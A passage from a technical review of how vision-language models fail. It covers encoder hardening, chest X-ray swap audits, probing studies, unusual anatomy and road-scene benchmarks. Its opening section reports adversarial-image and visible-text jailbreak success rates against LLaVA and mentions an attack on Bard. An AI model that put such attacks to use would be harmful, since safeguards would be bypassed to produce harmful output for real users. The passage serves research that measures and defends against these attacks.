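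### Attacks that hardening does not cover

A hardened encoder does not make the language model refuse harmful requests. Schlarmann and colleagues gave LLaVA 40 such requests with an unperturbed image, and 12 succeeded with the original encoder and 13 with the hardened one, FARE. When they perturbed the images by up to 16/255, 24 requests succeeded with the original encoder and 15 with FARE. Hardening therefore prevented most of the additional successes caused by the perturbation.

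Attackers can also alter text. In *Robustness in Both Domains*, Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) hardened CLIP's text encoder against single-character changes, which raised its accuracy at classifying attacked news stories from 44.5% to 63.3%. Only models with hardened image and text encoders resisted attacks on both images and text. Hardening the text encoder doesn't directly protect a model like LLaVA, whose language model reads the question without using CLIP's text encoder.

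Adversarial training also doesn't cover visible changes, because it uses only images in which every colour value stays within a few steps of the original. A sticker on a road sign or a printed instruction held up to a camera changes some values by far more. Malik, Shamshad and colleagues tested harmful requests accompanied by images that openly showed harmful words and scenes. These requests succeeded 62% of the time with CLIP and 48% of the time with their larger robust encoder. Some of that improvement may be because the robust encoder is worse at reading text.

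Hardening can make a model more vulnerable to ordinary conditions such as fog. As simulated fog increased from its lightest to its heaviest setting, caption scores fell by 14% with CLIP, 57% with the larger robust encoder and 84% with FARE.

The evidence also comes from a narrow set of models and images. These experiments used LLaVA-1.5 and OpenFlamingo, both from 2023, on everyday photographs, and did not test whole models on medical scans or road scenes. Only the developer of a closed model can replace its encoder to see whether its answers become more reliable, as was done with LLaVA. Keeping an encoder secret does not make it safe, since Schlarmann and colleagues cite a successful attack on Google's Bard that used larger perturbations.

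## What limits models that read medical images?

Medical images seem harder for a visual encoder than everyday photographs. The answer may depend on a faint line at the edge of a lung, a kind of detail that captions on the web seldom mention. The encoder is therefore a plausible cause when a model misreads a scan. Studies from 2025 and 2026 found many misread scans, but they mostly examined the answers or the inside of the language model, so they provide more evidence about later processing than about the encoder itself.

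### Swapping one patient's X-ray for another's

In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) asked eight systems 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. Of the questions, 1,852 ask whether a named finding, such as pneumonia, is present. In 452 of these, the finding is always present and a radiologist has drawn a box around it. The other 1,400 include both present and absent findings. The remaining 696 questions ask whether a sentence from a radiology report fits the image, and 576 of those sentences contain a planted error.

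Five of the eight systems are vision-language models, two of them built for medicine. Two more are language models that received only the question, as controls. The eighth has no language model and combines RAD-DINO, a DINOv2-type encoder trained on unlabeled X-rays, with a simple classifier for each finding.

The main test keeps the question and swaps the X-ray. Lotfinia and colleagues calculated two rates, using only questions that a system had answered correctly with the original X-ray. The unrelated-image answer rate (UAR) is the share of those answers that stay the same after a same-label swap, in which the new X-ray comes from another patient for whom the correct answer is the same. The opposite-label flip rate (OFR) is the share that change after an opposite-label swap, which reverses the correct answer.

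Suppose a system answered 200 questions correctly. It keeps 160 of those answers after the same-label swap, so its UAR is 80%, and changes 100 of them after the opposite-label swap, so its OFR is 50%. Some of the 100 changes may have nothing to do with the finding, because the system also changed 40 answers when the correct answer had not changed. Subtracting that background rate gives

$$\text{OFR} - (100 - \text{UAR}) = 50 - 20 = 30 \text{ points}.$$

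A system that always answers "yes" scores 0 − 0 = 0, and one that flips a coin scores 50 − 50 = 0. The table gives the results for the questions about findings.

| System | UAR (%) | OFR (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO classifier | 82.3 | 59.5 | 41.8 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 77.7 | 53.6 | 30.9 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B (medical) | 76.1 | 53.5 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 74.3 | 48.4 | 22.7 |
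| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 86.4 | 15.0 | 1.4 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B (medical) | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MedGemma-27B, text only | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B, text only | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

By this measure, the first four systems use the image, but they leave about half of their correct answers unchanged when an X-ray with the opposite label replaces the original. The systems fell into the same groups on 1,380 questions from a second hospital.

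The flip rates of the image-using systems don't show that these systems take half their answers from the wording of the question. The RAD-DINO classifier uses only the image, apart from a fixed lean towards "yes" or "no" for each finding, yet 40.5% of its correct answers stay the same when the X-ray is swapped for one with the opposite label. With only two possible answers, an unchanged answer is wrong for the new X-ray, and a system can give one because it ignored the image or because it misread it. The flip rates therefore fit an encoder bottleneck as well as they fit an extraction bottleneck.

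Even when an answer flips, the cause may be something other than the disease. Lotfinia and colleagues matched the replacement X-rays on only one finding, so other findings, medical devices and the direction of the X-ray beam could differ. On the 680 questions where both replacements had the same view as the original, the four systems' differences were smaller, at 16.1 to 33.5 points.

### Correct answers without an X-ray

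LLaVA-Med's failure is easier to locate. Every answer it gave was "yes", and its correct answers all stayed the same when random noise or a photograph of a cat replaced the X-ray. A working encoder would give a cat and a chest X-ray different features, so the image must have lost its influence after the encoder. A shortage of visual tokens doesn't explain this, because an image added 578 tokens to LLaVA-Med's prompt and only 66 to Qwen3-VL's. However, Lotfinia and colleagues ran a converted copy of LLaVA-Med that they had not compared with the original, so the conversion could have caused the failure.

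Mistral-Small is harder to classify. Its answers changed about as often when the correct answer stayed the same as when the correct answer reversed, and it answered "yes" to only 8.4% of the questions about findings. The audit used a version compressed to 4 bits per weight, which may also have affected its answers.

Ordinary accuracy hid both failures. MedGemma-27B scored 55.3% on the pooled questions without any X-rays, higher than LLaVA-Med (47.9%) and Mistral-Small (46.6%) scored with them. On the 452 questions where the finding is always present, it scored 91.8% because it answers "yes" to nearly everything. On the 1,400 mixed questions, it scored 46.4%, below the 53.6% it would have scored by always answering "no".

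Lotfinia and colleagues therefore also compared the systems' balanced accuracy on the 1,976 questions whose answer depends on the X-ray. Gemma scored 63.4%, Qwen3-VL 61.0% and MedGemma-1.5 57.4%, against 53.0% for MedGemma-27B without images. The first three models get some information from the X-ray, but not much, since they led this control by only 10.4, 7.7 and 4.6 points on the questions they shared with it.

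### A small classifier on the same questions

The RAD-DINO classifier's accuracy of 72.2% and Gemma's 68.8% cover different sets of questions, because the classifier could not answer the 696 questions about report sentences. On the 1,852 questions about findings, which all the systems received, balanced accuracy among the four systems that used images ranged from 62.3% for Qwen3-VL to 68.5% for the classifier. On the mixed questions alone, the classifier led every other system by at least 3.2 points.

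This is weaker evidence than Fu and colleagues' similar comparison, which used the same encoder on both sides. None of the audited models uses RAD-DINO as its encoder. RAD-DINO's pretraining data also included more than 590,000 X-rays from the two collections the audit drew on, and its classifiers were trained on labelled examples of the same findings.

Those training examples include the X-rays for 289 of the 1,400 mixed questions in the test. Memorization doesn't seem to explain the classifier's lead, though, since its balanced accuracy was lower on those questions (61.9%) than on the rest (66.9%).

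The result shows that the X-rays contain somewhat more information than the vision-language models' answers reflect. It can't show whether the models' own encoders capture that information. Testing that would require training the same kind of classifier on each encoder's features. A specialized encoder also doesn't solve the problem by itself, because 68.5% would be a poor score for a diagnostic tool.

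### The gap to radiologists

Two radiologists scored 86.0% and 82.0% on a balanced set of 200 cases, while the eight systems scored between 50.0% and 73.0%. The four image-using systems found the abnormality about as often as the radiologists did, but answered "yes" in 40% to 49% of the cases where it was absent. In a clinic, false alarms at that rate would send many patients for needless tests.

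Part of this gap may come from image resolution. The radiologists saw the images at 512 by 512 pixels and the systems at 224 by 224, about a fifth as many pixels. The answers used for scoring are also imperfect, because software extracted them from written reports, and the two radiologists agreed with each other on only 81% of the cases.

To test whether the systems rely on the right part of the X-ray, Lotfinia and colleagues also blacked out the box a radiologist had drawn. This changed 33.5% of MedGemma-1.5's correct answers, 29.8% of Gemma's and 17.5% of Qwen3-VL's. A black rectangle of the same size elsewhere, usually at the mirrored position, changed 15.3%, 9.6% and 13.5%. All three therefore rely on the marked region, though Qwen3-VL does so only slightly.

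A low figure on this test doesn't prove that a system ignores the disease. Hiding the box changed 38.4% of one radiologist's correct answers but only 13.3% of the other's and 6.3% of the RAD-DINO classifier's. Evidence often remains outside the box, and one of the radiologists judged that only 50 of 100 boxes covered the main location of the finding.

The systems' confidence would not have helped an operator much, since their average confidence in wrong answers ranged from about 81% to 98%. All three vision-language models that use the image were also slightly less confident in correct answers that changed when the marked region was hidden than in correct answers that stayed the same.

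### Reading the answer from inside the model

The audit examines only each model's inputs and outputs. *MedProb* (Nourbakhsh, Yang and Rios, 2026) examines models' internal representations, using questions from three medical benchmarks: PATH-VQA, which covers pathology, and SLAKE and VQA-RAD, which cover radiology. The researchers trained each linear probe on the last prompt token's vector at one layer of the language model, using up to 1,000 labelled examples. They chose which layer to use with a separate set of questions.

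The probes were far more accurate than the models' own answers. For Qwen3-VL-2B, average accuracy over the three benchmarks rose from 66.4% with ordinary prompting to 80.3% with a probe. For Qwen3-VL-30B, it rose from 73.4% to 84.6%, so the smaller model with a probe beat the larger model without one. Awkwardly worded answers explain only a little of the gap. Across nine pairings of model and benchmark, choosing the option the model gave the highest probability raised average accuracy from 59.8% to 64.4%, while the probes reached 78.6%.

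If the last token holds the answer, the encoder, the connector and most of the language model have worked, and the failure comes very late. But a probe trained on 1,000 labelled examples can also learn which answers tend to be correct on a benchmark. Nourbakhsh and colleagues checked this for two models by retraining the probes with every image replaced by a blank one. The table shows accuracy in percent.

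| Model and benchmark | Prompted | Probe | Probe, blank image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-11B, SLAKE | 69.9 | 82.4 | 67.2 |
| Llama-3.2-11B, VQA-RAD | 68.1 | 76.0 | 68.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, SLAKE | 76.6 | 84.1 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, VQA-RAD | 69.6 | 75.3 | 68.4 |

On VQA-RAD, a probe given no scans scored about as well as the full model did with them. Much of the probes' success there comes from regularities in the questions. Using the real image still raised the probes' scores by about 7 points on VQA-RAD and 15 to 16 on SLAKE, so some visual evidence reached the last token. This supports an extraction bottleneck, but a smaller one than the raw gap between probing and prompting suggests.

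The largest gap is on PATH-VQA, where Qwen3-VL-2B went from 56.8% to 83.8%. This gap is suspect because the blank-image results do not cover PATH-VQA, and probes trained on it scored only 53% to 57% on the radiology benchmarks. Nourbakhsh and colleagues attribute those low scores to specialized features for pathology, but the probes would also score poorly if they had learned how PATH-VQA words its true and false statements.

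Fine-tuning two models on PATH-VQA's full training set closed the gap between their ordinary answers and the probes. The probes stayed ahead on SLAKE (84.7% against 79.5%) and VQA-RAD (70.3% against 59.5%). Comparing the probes with fine-tuned models is fairer, because these models have also seen every labelled example the probes saw. The results suggest that the PATH-VQA gap came mostly from too little training on the task, and that in radiology a more persistent problem keeps the models from answering correctly.

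Sensitivity to the order of answer options is an error that arises entirely after the encoder. Listing the correct option first instead of last raised InternVL3-1B's accuracy by 10.5 points, although the image stayed the same.

Medical training did not reliably make the answers easier for a probe to read. Nourbakhsh and colleagues compared 14 general models with medical versions built on the same architecture, and the general model's probe was more accurate in six pairs. MedGemma-4B's probe was 4.9 points less accurate than Gemma-4B's. MediX-R1-2B, which was trained with reinforcement learning, had the largest gain, at 11.3 points. Nourbakhsh and colleagues suggest that this method shapes the model's features better. MediX-R1 was also trained on data from all three benchmarks, which could explain the gain, though the MedMO models were too and gained nothing.

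In some cases both the probe and the prompted model were wrong. Nourbakhsh and colleagues examined 300 responses by hand and concluded that the deficit in such cases lies in the model's "perceptual encoding". These cases are the study's best candidates for an encoder bottleneck, but the evidence is weak because the detail could have been lost anywhere before the last token, or the linear probe could have missed it. A probe on the encoder's own patch vectors would narrow down the cause.

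### Two models that found no collapsed lungs

Averages over many findings can hide a failure on one of them. In the chest X-ray audit, the four systems that used the images changed 67% to 92% of their correct answers about pneumonia and consolidation when the X-ray was swapped for one with the opposite label. But three of the four changed less than 6% of their correct answers about atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung.

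In *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, Kale and Bajwa (2026) tested five open models on seven findings, with 432 positive and 432 negative X-rays for each. One finding was pneumothorax, in which air escapes around the lung and makes it collapse, and which can kill within hours if untreated. HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B found none of the 432 cases, while Lingshu-7B found 67% and MedGemma-4B 38%.

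The output of the two failing models gave no indication that they were failing. Qwen2.5-VL described the sign a doctor would look for and then stated that it was absent. Its average confidence on the pneumothorax questions was 97.6%, but only half of its answers were correct.

Kale and Bajwa ruled out several simple explanations for the failures. Qwen2.5-VL found none of the cases under any of four prompts. It also found none of 100 cases at either 512 or 1,024 pixels, so shrinking the image was not the cause. It recognized the images as chest X-rays every time. A version with 72 billion parameters found only 19 of the 432 cases. On a second collection, in which radiologists had outlined each pneumothorax, both models again missed all 432, including the 144 largest.

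Lingshu is the most informative comparison because it is a medical version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Its success shows that this architecture can detect a collapsed lung. HuatuoGPT-Vision also had medical training on the same base, so the kind of training evidently matters. But if Lingshu's training changed both the encoder and the language model, the improvement could have come from either.

Kale and Bajwa trained linear probes on the language model's last layer, at the point where it produces its answer, to test whether the failing models encode the finding at all. The table shows how well different scores separate X-rays with a pneumothorax from those without (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect).

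| Model | Model's own "yes" score | Probe | Probe, no chest drain visible | Probe, outlined cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lingshu-7B | 0.841 | 0.786 | 0.598 | 0.851 |
| MedGemma-4B | 0.795 | 0.819 | 0.631 | 0.891 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 0.641 | 0.613 | 0.411 | 0.746 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.586 | 0.545 | 0.421 | 0.716 |

Kale and Bajwa conclude that the failing models represent the finding but suppress it in their output. The first column makes suppression look like a small part of the problem. Suppose the scores of positive and negative cases follow bell curves of equal width whose centres lie d standard deviations apart. Then the separation is Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and the best balanced accuracy that any threshold could give is

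$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{2}\right).$$

The formula gives about 56% for Qwen2.5-VL's 0.586 and about 60% for HuatuoGPT-Vision's 0.641. For Lingshu it gives 76%, close to the 76.7% the model achieved. Making the two failing models more likely to answer "yes" would mostly have produced false alarms.

Doctors treat a pneumothorax by putting a tube into the chest to drain the air, and many of the positive X-rays show this tube. On the 92 positive cases without one (third column), the probes for the two failing models scored below chance. The probes may have been detecting the treatment rather than the disease.

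Probes that seem to detect a pneumothorax may instead be detecting the chest drain used to treat it. To address this, Kale and Bajwa rely on cases where a radiologist outlined the pneumothorax, which confirms that it is there. But patients with a confirmed pneumothorax are still more likely than others to have a drain, so the outlines don't rule out this explanation. Kale and Bajwa also removed the direction in the features that best marks a drain. This changed the probes' scores by at most 0.067, so drains probably don't fully explain the scores.

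This failure can't yet be traced to one component. The scores on the outlined cases suggest that some evidence reaches the language model but isn't used. The scores on the drain-free cases are consistent with an encoder that barely captures the thin line at the edge of the lung. All the probes read the language model, so they can't distinguish information lost in the encoder from information lost on the way to the last layer.

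### Silencing parts of the language model

In *CRAFT*, Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) studied two errors in Hulu-Med 4B and InternVL3.5 4B. The models sometimes followed a misleading sentence that contradicted the scan, and sometimes gave a diagnosis when the relevant part of the image was hidden. To study the first error, the researchers ran each model with and without the misleading sentence. They then copied the language model's internal state from the run without the sentence into the run with it, one layer at a time, to see which layers restored the right answer. Within those layers, they silenced individual attention heads, the units that move information between tokens. Fewer than 1% of heads had a strong effect on this error and little effect on normal answers. Silencing selected heads reduced how often the models followed misleading text by up to 41 percentage points. The image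 and the encoder stayed the same, so the errors this corrected came from the language model. Silencing a different set of heads made the models say more often that they could not tell when the evidence was hidden. No encoder could have supplied that evidence, so the error was giving a diagnosis at all. But Zhu and colleagues created both situations on purpose, so their results don't show how many ordinary misreadings have the same cause.

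### Six fingers and fused kidneys

The medical studies discussed so far tested open models. *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2025) included closed ones, among them GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. All three are more than a year old, and newer models may do better. The benchmark has 100 images of unusual anatomy, such as a hand with six fingers or two kidneys fused into one, and 100 matching images of typical anatomy. The questions are simple, for example how many kidneys the image shows.

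Average accuracy across 25 models was 71% on typical anatomy and 28% on unusual anatomy. GPT-5 fell from 79.9% to 43.9% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet from 81.1% to 26.0%. Three medical students averaged 91.2% on typical anatomy and 83.0% on unusual anatomy, so people still in training could see most of the unusual features.

The models' wrong answers usually described typical anatomy. For fused kidneys, the models answered "two" in 96% of cases. Mayer and colleagues conclude that expectations learned in training override what the image shows. The pattern of errors is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the typical answer is often the most obvious wrong answer. About 88% of GPT-5's errors on unusual anatomy matched typical anatomy, but so did about 69% of the students' errors.

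Other results support the conclusion better. When told that rare variants might appear, every model in that test except one became 4 to 14 points more accurate on unusual anatomy, with no change to the encoder. When Mayer and colleagues reversed the expectation set by the language, the accuracy gap between typical and unusual anatomy also reversed. Some of the visual evidence must therefore have been available to the language model.

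Most of the errors remained, though, even with larger models and more time to reason. In the Qwen3-VL family, going from 2 billion to 235 billion parameters raised accuracy on typical anatomy from 71.0% to 78.0% but left it at about 25% on unusual anatomy. Giving GPT-5, Claude and Gemini more time to reason changed their scores on unusual anatomy by at most four points. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-VL 235B still did worse on the unusual images when asked to draw a box around each structure before any counting.

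An expectation in the language model could distort the boxes as it does the counts. But an encoder trained on millions of images of ordinary bodies may give a fused kidney nearly the same features as two separate ones, leaving the language model little evidence of the fusion to override. In the open models, researchers could help distinguish these explanations by training a probe to tell fused from separate kidneys using the encoder's patch vectors. Only the developers of GPT-5, Gemini and Claude can run that test on those models.

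## What limits models that interpret road scenes?

A vision-language model in an automated car can act as an adviser or as the driver, as Theodoridis and colleagues describe. An adviser recommends a manoeuvre, such as slowing down, and a conventional planner works out the path. A model that drives produces the path or the control commands itself. If an adviser misses a pedestrian, the planner may still detect the person because it also receives the sensor data, but a model that drives alone has no such backup.

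The memory in a car's computer limits the size of the model it can run. *Evaluating Small Vision-Language Models on Distance-Dependent Traffic Perception* (Theodoridis, Brophy and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of NVIDIA's Jetson AGX Orin, a common choice for self-driving cars, which has 64 GB of memory. A model with 78 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, needs 156 GB to load, while one with two billion needs 4 GB. Much of the evidence on road scenes therefore comes from models with fewer than four billion parameters.

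### Street scenes that differ in one fact

The driving-simulator study by Theodoridis and colleagues gives the most detailed account of where such models lose information. Each image set, made in the simulator CARLA, varies one of four facts:

- presence: whether a pedestrian or a traffic barrel is ahead
- count: how many pedestrians or barrels there are, from zero to four
- position: which of a truck's blinkers is on, or which side of the road a pedestrian is on
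- orientation: whether a pedestrian or a bicycle is heading left or right

The researchers repeated almost every set at 5, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 metres. For each possible answer at each distance, they usually trained the probes on 400 images and tested them on 50 from a different simulated town, so the probes could not succeed by memorizing streets.

The study covers Ovis2.5, InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL, two versions of VST (a model trained for spatial reasoning) and DriveFusionQA (a model trained for driving). The researchers placed probes after every layer of the encoder and the language model, and after the connector. Because the counting questions have five options and the others have two, they corrected each accuracy a for the accuracy c expected from guessing:

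$$a' = \frac{a-c}{1-c}$$

A corrected score of 0% means guessing and 100% means no errors. An accuracy of 90% on a yes-or-no question becomes 80%.

Presence was the easiest fact to read, with probes almost perfect at 5 to 20 metres from the middle-to-late layers of the encoder onwards. Counts were harder to read in the encoder but became clearer in the language model. In Ovis2.5, the corrected score for pedestrian counts at 10 metres rose from 67.6% at layer 12 of the language model to 87.8% at layer 16.

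The truck's blinkers show how a fact can exist only in the layout of the patches. Probes on a single average of the encoder's patch vectors had a corrected score close to zero. With separate averages for left and right, the score at 5 metres was about 85% for Ovis2.5 and 73% for Qwen3-VL. The encoder had evidently registered a lit blinker and its location, but had not produced a feature that meant "left blinker". The language model then made the fact explicit. In most models, the corrected score rose from roughly 10% to 90% within one or two of the language model's middle layers.

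A pedestrian's direction was hard to read even at 5 metres. At that distance, only the probes with separate left and right averages detected it, and only partly, in the middle layers of the encoder and mainly in Ovis2.5 and Qwen3-VL. A bicycle's direction was easier to read at short range, perhaps because a bicycle is larger, but the score was close to zero from 20 metres onwards.

### How much does distance erase?

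The gap between near and far objects affected every fact and first appeared in the encoder. Theodoridis and colleagues conclude that the encoder is the main bottleneck at long range. That is plausible, but their averaging method probably exaggerates the loss.

Suppose a pedestrian covers k of an image's n patches and changes each of those vectors by δ. The average over all patches then changes by only

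$$\frac{k}{n}\,\delta.$$

With 14-pixel patches at full resolution, the pedestrian covers about 160 of roughly 10,800 patches (1.5%) at 5 metres, and about a hundredth as many at 50 metres. A probe on the average of the patch vectors could therefore miss a person whom one or two of those vectors represent clearly. Self-attention may reduce this effect by spreading the information to other patches.

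Some evidence suggests that the probes missed such detail. For a pedestrian at 50 metres, the corrected score in Ovis2.5 rose by 32% between the first and last layers of the language model. The later layers receive no new information about the image, so the encoder must have passed on more than the early probes could detect.

The blinkers are a better candidate for an encoder bottleneck. At 20 metres and beyond, the language model did not identify which blinker was on. The images still contained some evidence, since people answered a similar question correctly more than 60% of the time even at 50 metres, against 33% for guessing. But these results don't rule out that individual patch vectors contained this information and the language model failed to extract it.

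### Readable at the last layer, wrong in the answer

To compare probes directly with the models' answers, Theodoridis and colleagues trained separate probes on the vector from which the language model chooses its first word. The table shows ordinary accuracy in percent at a distance of 5 metres, or 10 metres for the side-of-road question. The encoder probes used a single average over the whole image.

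| Model and question | Encoder probe | Probe on last layer | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, pedestrian present | 99.8 | 95.7 | 94.0 |
| Qwen3-VL, truck's blinker | 52.8 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| InternVL3.5, truck's blinker | 53.9 | 99.9 | 50.0 |
| DriveFusionQA, side of road | 71.5 | 99.0 | 63.0 |
| Qwen3-VL, pedestrian's direction | 58.0 | 60.5 | 45.0 |
| Qwen3-VL, bicycle's direction | 80.1 | 75.0 | 40.0 |

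The blinker's position could be read from InternVL3.5's last layer, yet the model scored exactly what it would have by always giving the same answer. From the encoder probe alone, this failure would have looked like an encoder bottleneck.

The way the question was asked could produce the same failure in a model that otherwise answered perfectly. The main test listed the possible answers in the prompt. A second test left them out and compared the probabilities the model gave to "left" and "right". With the same images and encoder, Qwen3-VL's accuracy on the blinkers fell from 100% to 52%.

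Some errors may occur because these models choose from about 150,000 tokens, several of which can express nearly the same answer. If a model divides its probability for "two" among fragments such as "tw", a wrong answer can receive the highest score. A simple classifier that read the scores of a few such tokens often recovered most of the lost accuracy. In other cases it recovered nothing, or relied on tokens unrelated to the answer, so this explanation accounts for only some of the errors.

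Theodoridis and colleagues call a wrong answer a cognitive failure if probes can still read the relevant fact at the last layer. Such a failure is always an extraction bottleneck. If probes cannot read the fact there, they call the failure perceptual. A perceptual failure can arise in the encoder, the connector or the language model, so replacing the encoder will not always fix it. In InternVL3.5, the connector sharply reduced how well probes could read orientation. In Ovis2.5, the encoder kept enough layout to indicate a bicycle's direction at short range, but the language model did not turn this into an explicit feature as it had with the blinkers. The researchers identify the language model as the main bottleneck for orientation at short distances.

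An intervention suggests that the models use some of the information the probes found. The researchers took the direction in the features that a probe had learned for "no pedestrian" and added it to the visual tokens inside the language model. The models then described the same street without the person for 94% to 100% of the pedestrian images with a usable description, depending on the model. The criterion was lenient, since an image counted as a success if the intervention worked at any one of several strengths. The intervention did not have the expected effect for orientation.

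Spatial or driving-specific training made little difference to which facts probes could read from the models, or where in the models they could read them, but it changed some answers. The version of VST with additional reinforcement learning answered 81% of the blinker questions correctly, against 58% for the version without it, while probes on the last layer scored at least 98% for both. DriveFusionQA detected every nearby pedestrian and barrel but scored 50% on the blinkers, where the probe reached 89.2%. Changing its features for the number of pedestrians altered its description in only 3 of 38 cases (8%), compared with 74% to 98% for the other models. It often wrote a stock sentence about the car driving slowly forward. Its training on driving may have weakened the link between what it encodes and what it writes, though the experiments did not isolate that cause.

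### Models against people at a distance

The same group's benchmark, DTPQA, tests models' answers to simple questions about simulated and real traffic scenes, again at distances from 5 to 50 metres. Theodoridis and colleagues compared nine small models and one large one with 23 people. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over distances.

| Question | Guessing | People | InternVL3-78B | Ovis2-2B | Qwen2.5-VL-3B |
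|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians crossing? (simulated) | 50.0 | 95.7 | 85.9 | 71.5 | 17.3 |
| How many are crossing? (simulated) | 20.0 | 81.4 | 75.9 | 52.1 | 61.0 |
| Truck's blinker (simulated) | 33.3 | 80.4 | 39.9 | 44.6 | 41.2 |
| Traffic sign (simulated) | 20.0 | 82.6 | 82.8 | 77.6 | 86.4 |
| Walking direction (real) | 50.0 | 92.0 | 48.0 | 51.3 | 51.6 |
| All ten question types | 37.0 | 84.7 | 66.1 | 59.4 | 50.2 |

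Ovis2-2B tied for the best overall score among the small models. On real photographs, no model could identify which way a person was walking, even at 5 metres, while human participants were nearly perfect up to 30 metres. The human figures are approximate because each participant answered only one question of each type at each distance. The labels for the real photographs also omit a few distant pedestrians who are visible on close inspection.

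Qwen2.5-VL-3B almost always answered "no" when asked whether pedestrians were crossing, yet it was the best small model at counting them. Its encoder must have captured many of the pedestrians that its yes-or-no answers missed. Replacing "crossing" with "traversing" in the presence question raised its score by 20.8 points. DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny's score fell by 33.2 points when the question became "Do you see any pedestrians currently crossing the road?" A better encoder would not necessarily prevent either problem.

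On simulated streets without pedestrians, all nine small models correctly answered every time that no one was there. When a pedestrian was present, the models missed them more often as the distance increased. A car that relied on these models would often fail to notice pedestrians, though it would rarely brake when none were there.

The evidence is mixed on whether a better encoder or a better language model would help more. Ovis2-2B and Ovis2-1B use the same encoder architecture, but Ovis2-2B, which has the larger language model, scored 59.4% overall, while Ovis2-1B scored 48.1%. Their connectors also differ in size, so the language model may not explain the whole gap. After testing 20 models on 12,000 questions about real road scenes, Li, Tian and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Fine-Grained Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models in Autonomous Driving* that improving the encoder may help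 more than enlarging the language model. However, published models rarely differ in only one component, so a ranking of them is weak support for that view.

### Answers to a black picture

A model can also do well on driving questions without seeing the road. In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark, DriveBench, from real street photographs and tested 12 models, all now at least two years old. They corrupted the photographs in 15 ways, including rain, darkness and camera failure, and in one condition replaced them with black images. The table shows accuracy on multiple-choice questions about how a road user is moving. Each question has three options, so guessing would score about 33%.

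| Respondent | Photograph | Black image |
|---|---|---|
| People | 93.3 | – |
| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 59.5 |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5 | 58.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 59.0 | 56.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 55.0 | 34.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 60.0 | 23.5 |

The photographs gave GPT-4o no measurable advantage. The questions name the camera and the object's coordinates, which can be enough to guess where the object is heading. Uneven answer frequencies also made guessing easier. In the data Xie and colleagues used to build the benchmark, "going straight" was the right answer to 78.6% of questions about the car's own behaviour. They rebalanced the answers, but LLaVA-1.5 still scored 50% by answering "going ahead" under every corruption. This suggests that "going ahead" was still the correct answer to about half the perception questions, in which case GPT-4o's 59% was only nine points better than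 a constant answer.

Qwen2-VL-72B's fall to 23.5% when black pictures replaced the photographs may be one of the better results in the table. The score is below guessing, which would make sense if the model often declined to answer, the right response to a black picture. LLaVA-NeXT also lost accuracy without the photographs, so its answers depended on them at least partly.

Corrupting the images lowered people's scores more than most models'. On questions about the car's own behaviour, people's score fell from 69.5 to 54.1, while GPT-4o's fell from 45.4 to 44.3. The drop in people's scores shows that corruption made useful evidence harder to see, and GPT-4o lost little because it had been using little of that evidence. The test can't determine whether GPT-4o's encoder failed to capture the evidence or its later layers didn't use it.

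Mammen, Mammen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, found a similar pattern in newer models with up to ten billion parameters. They added glare, fog, motion blur and lens obstructions to road images. On questions from French driving-theory tests, no model's accuracy changed by more than 2.2 percentage points, perhaps because knowing the rules is often enough to answer them. On questions about objects in street scenes, glare lowered the accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B from 42.1% to 29.5% and that of NVIDIA's driving model Alpamayo-1.5 from 50.0% to 45.1%. DriveFusionQA became slightly more accurate under every corruption, but its accuracy on clean images was only 35.3%.

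Qwen3.5-9B's confidence did not fall with its accuracy. The study reports expected calibration error, which measures the gap between confidence and accuracy. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence is the sum of its accuracy and this error:

$$\text{clean: } 42.1 + 49.5 = 91.6\%, \qquad \text{glare: } 29.5 + 63.4 = 92.9\%.$$

A car's software could not have relied on this confidence to recognize that glare was a problem.

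It may be possible to fix some of these errors without a new encoder. Mammen and colleagues tried a method that requires no retraining and uses a model's own attention to emphasize relevant parts of the image. It raised Alpamayo's accuracy on clean images by 7.4 points on the theory questions and 8.0 on the street scenes. But it lowered the model's score by 4.1 points on a benchmark of distances and directions of movement, and the results for other models were mixed.

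### From test images to vehicles

CARLA's images have simpler textures and less varied objects than real streets, so a probe that works on them might fail on a real road. Theodoridis and colleagues tested this by applying probes trained on simulated scenes at 5 metres to real photographs taken at about the same distance. The probes correctly detected whether a person was present in 82% to 98% of 168 photographs and counted people correctly in 62% to 90% of 52. The researchers did not test position, orientation or longer distances on real photographs. Models also fail to report walking direction in DTPQA's real photographs, but those results don't reveal where the information is lost.

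Larger models may not have the same bottlenecks. InternVL3-78B came much closer than the small models to human performance at detecting pedestrians, but it still guessed at their direction. Most of these tests also used single images, whereas a car records video, and a person's movement between frames reveals their direction even if the encoder can't tell it from posture. Many cars also carry radar or lidar, which can detect an obstacle that the vision-language model misses. But real streets are more cluttered than the simulated ones, and the simulator study avoided night scenes except in the question about blinkers.

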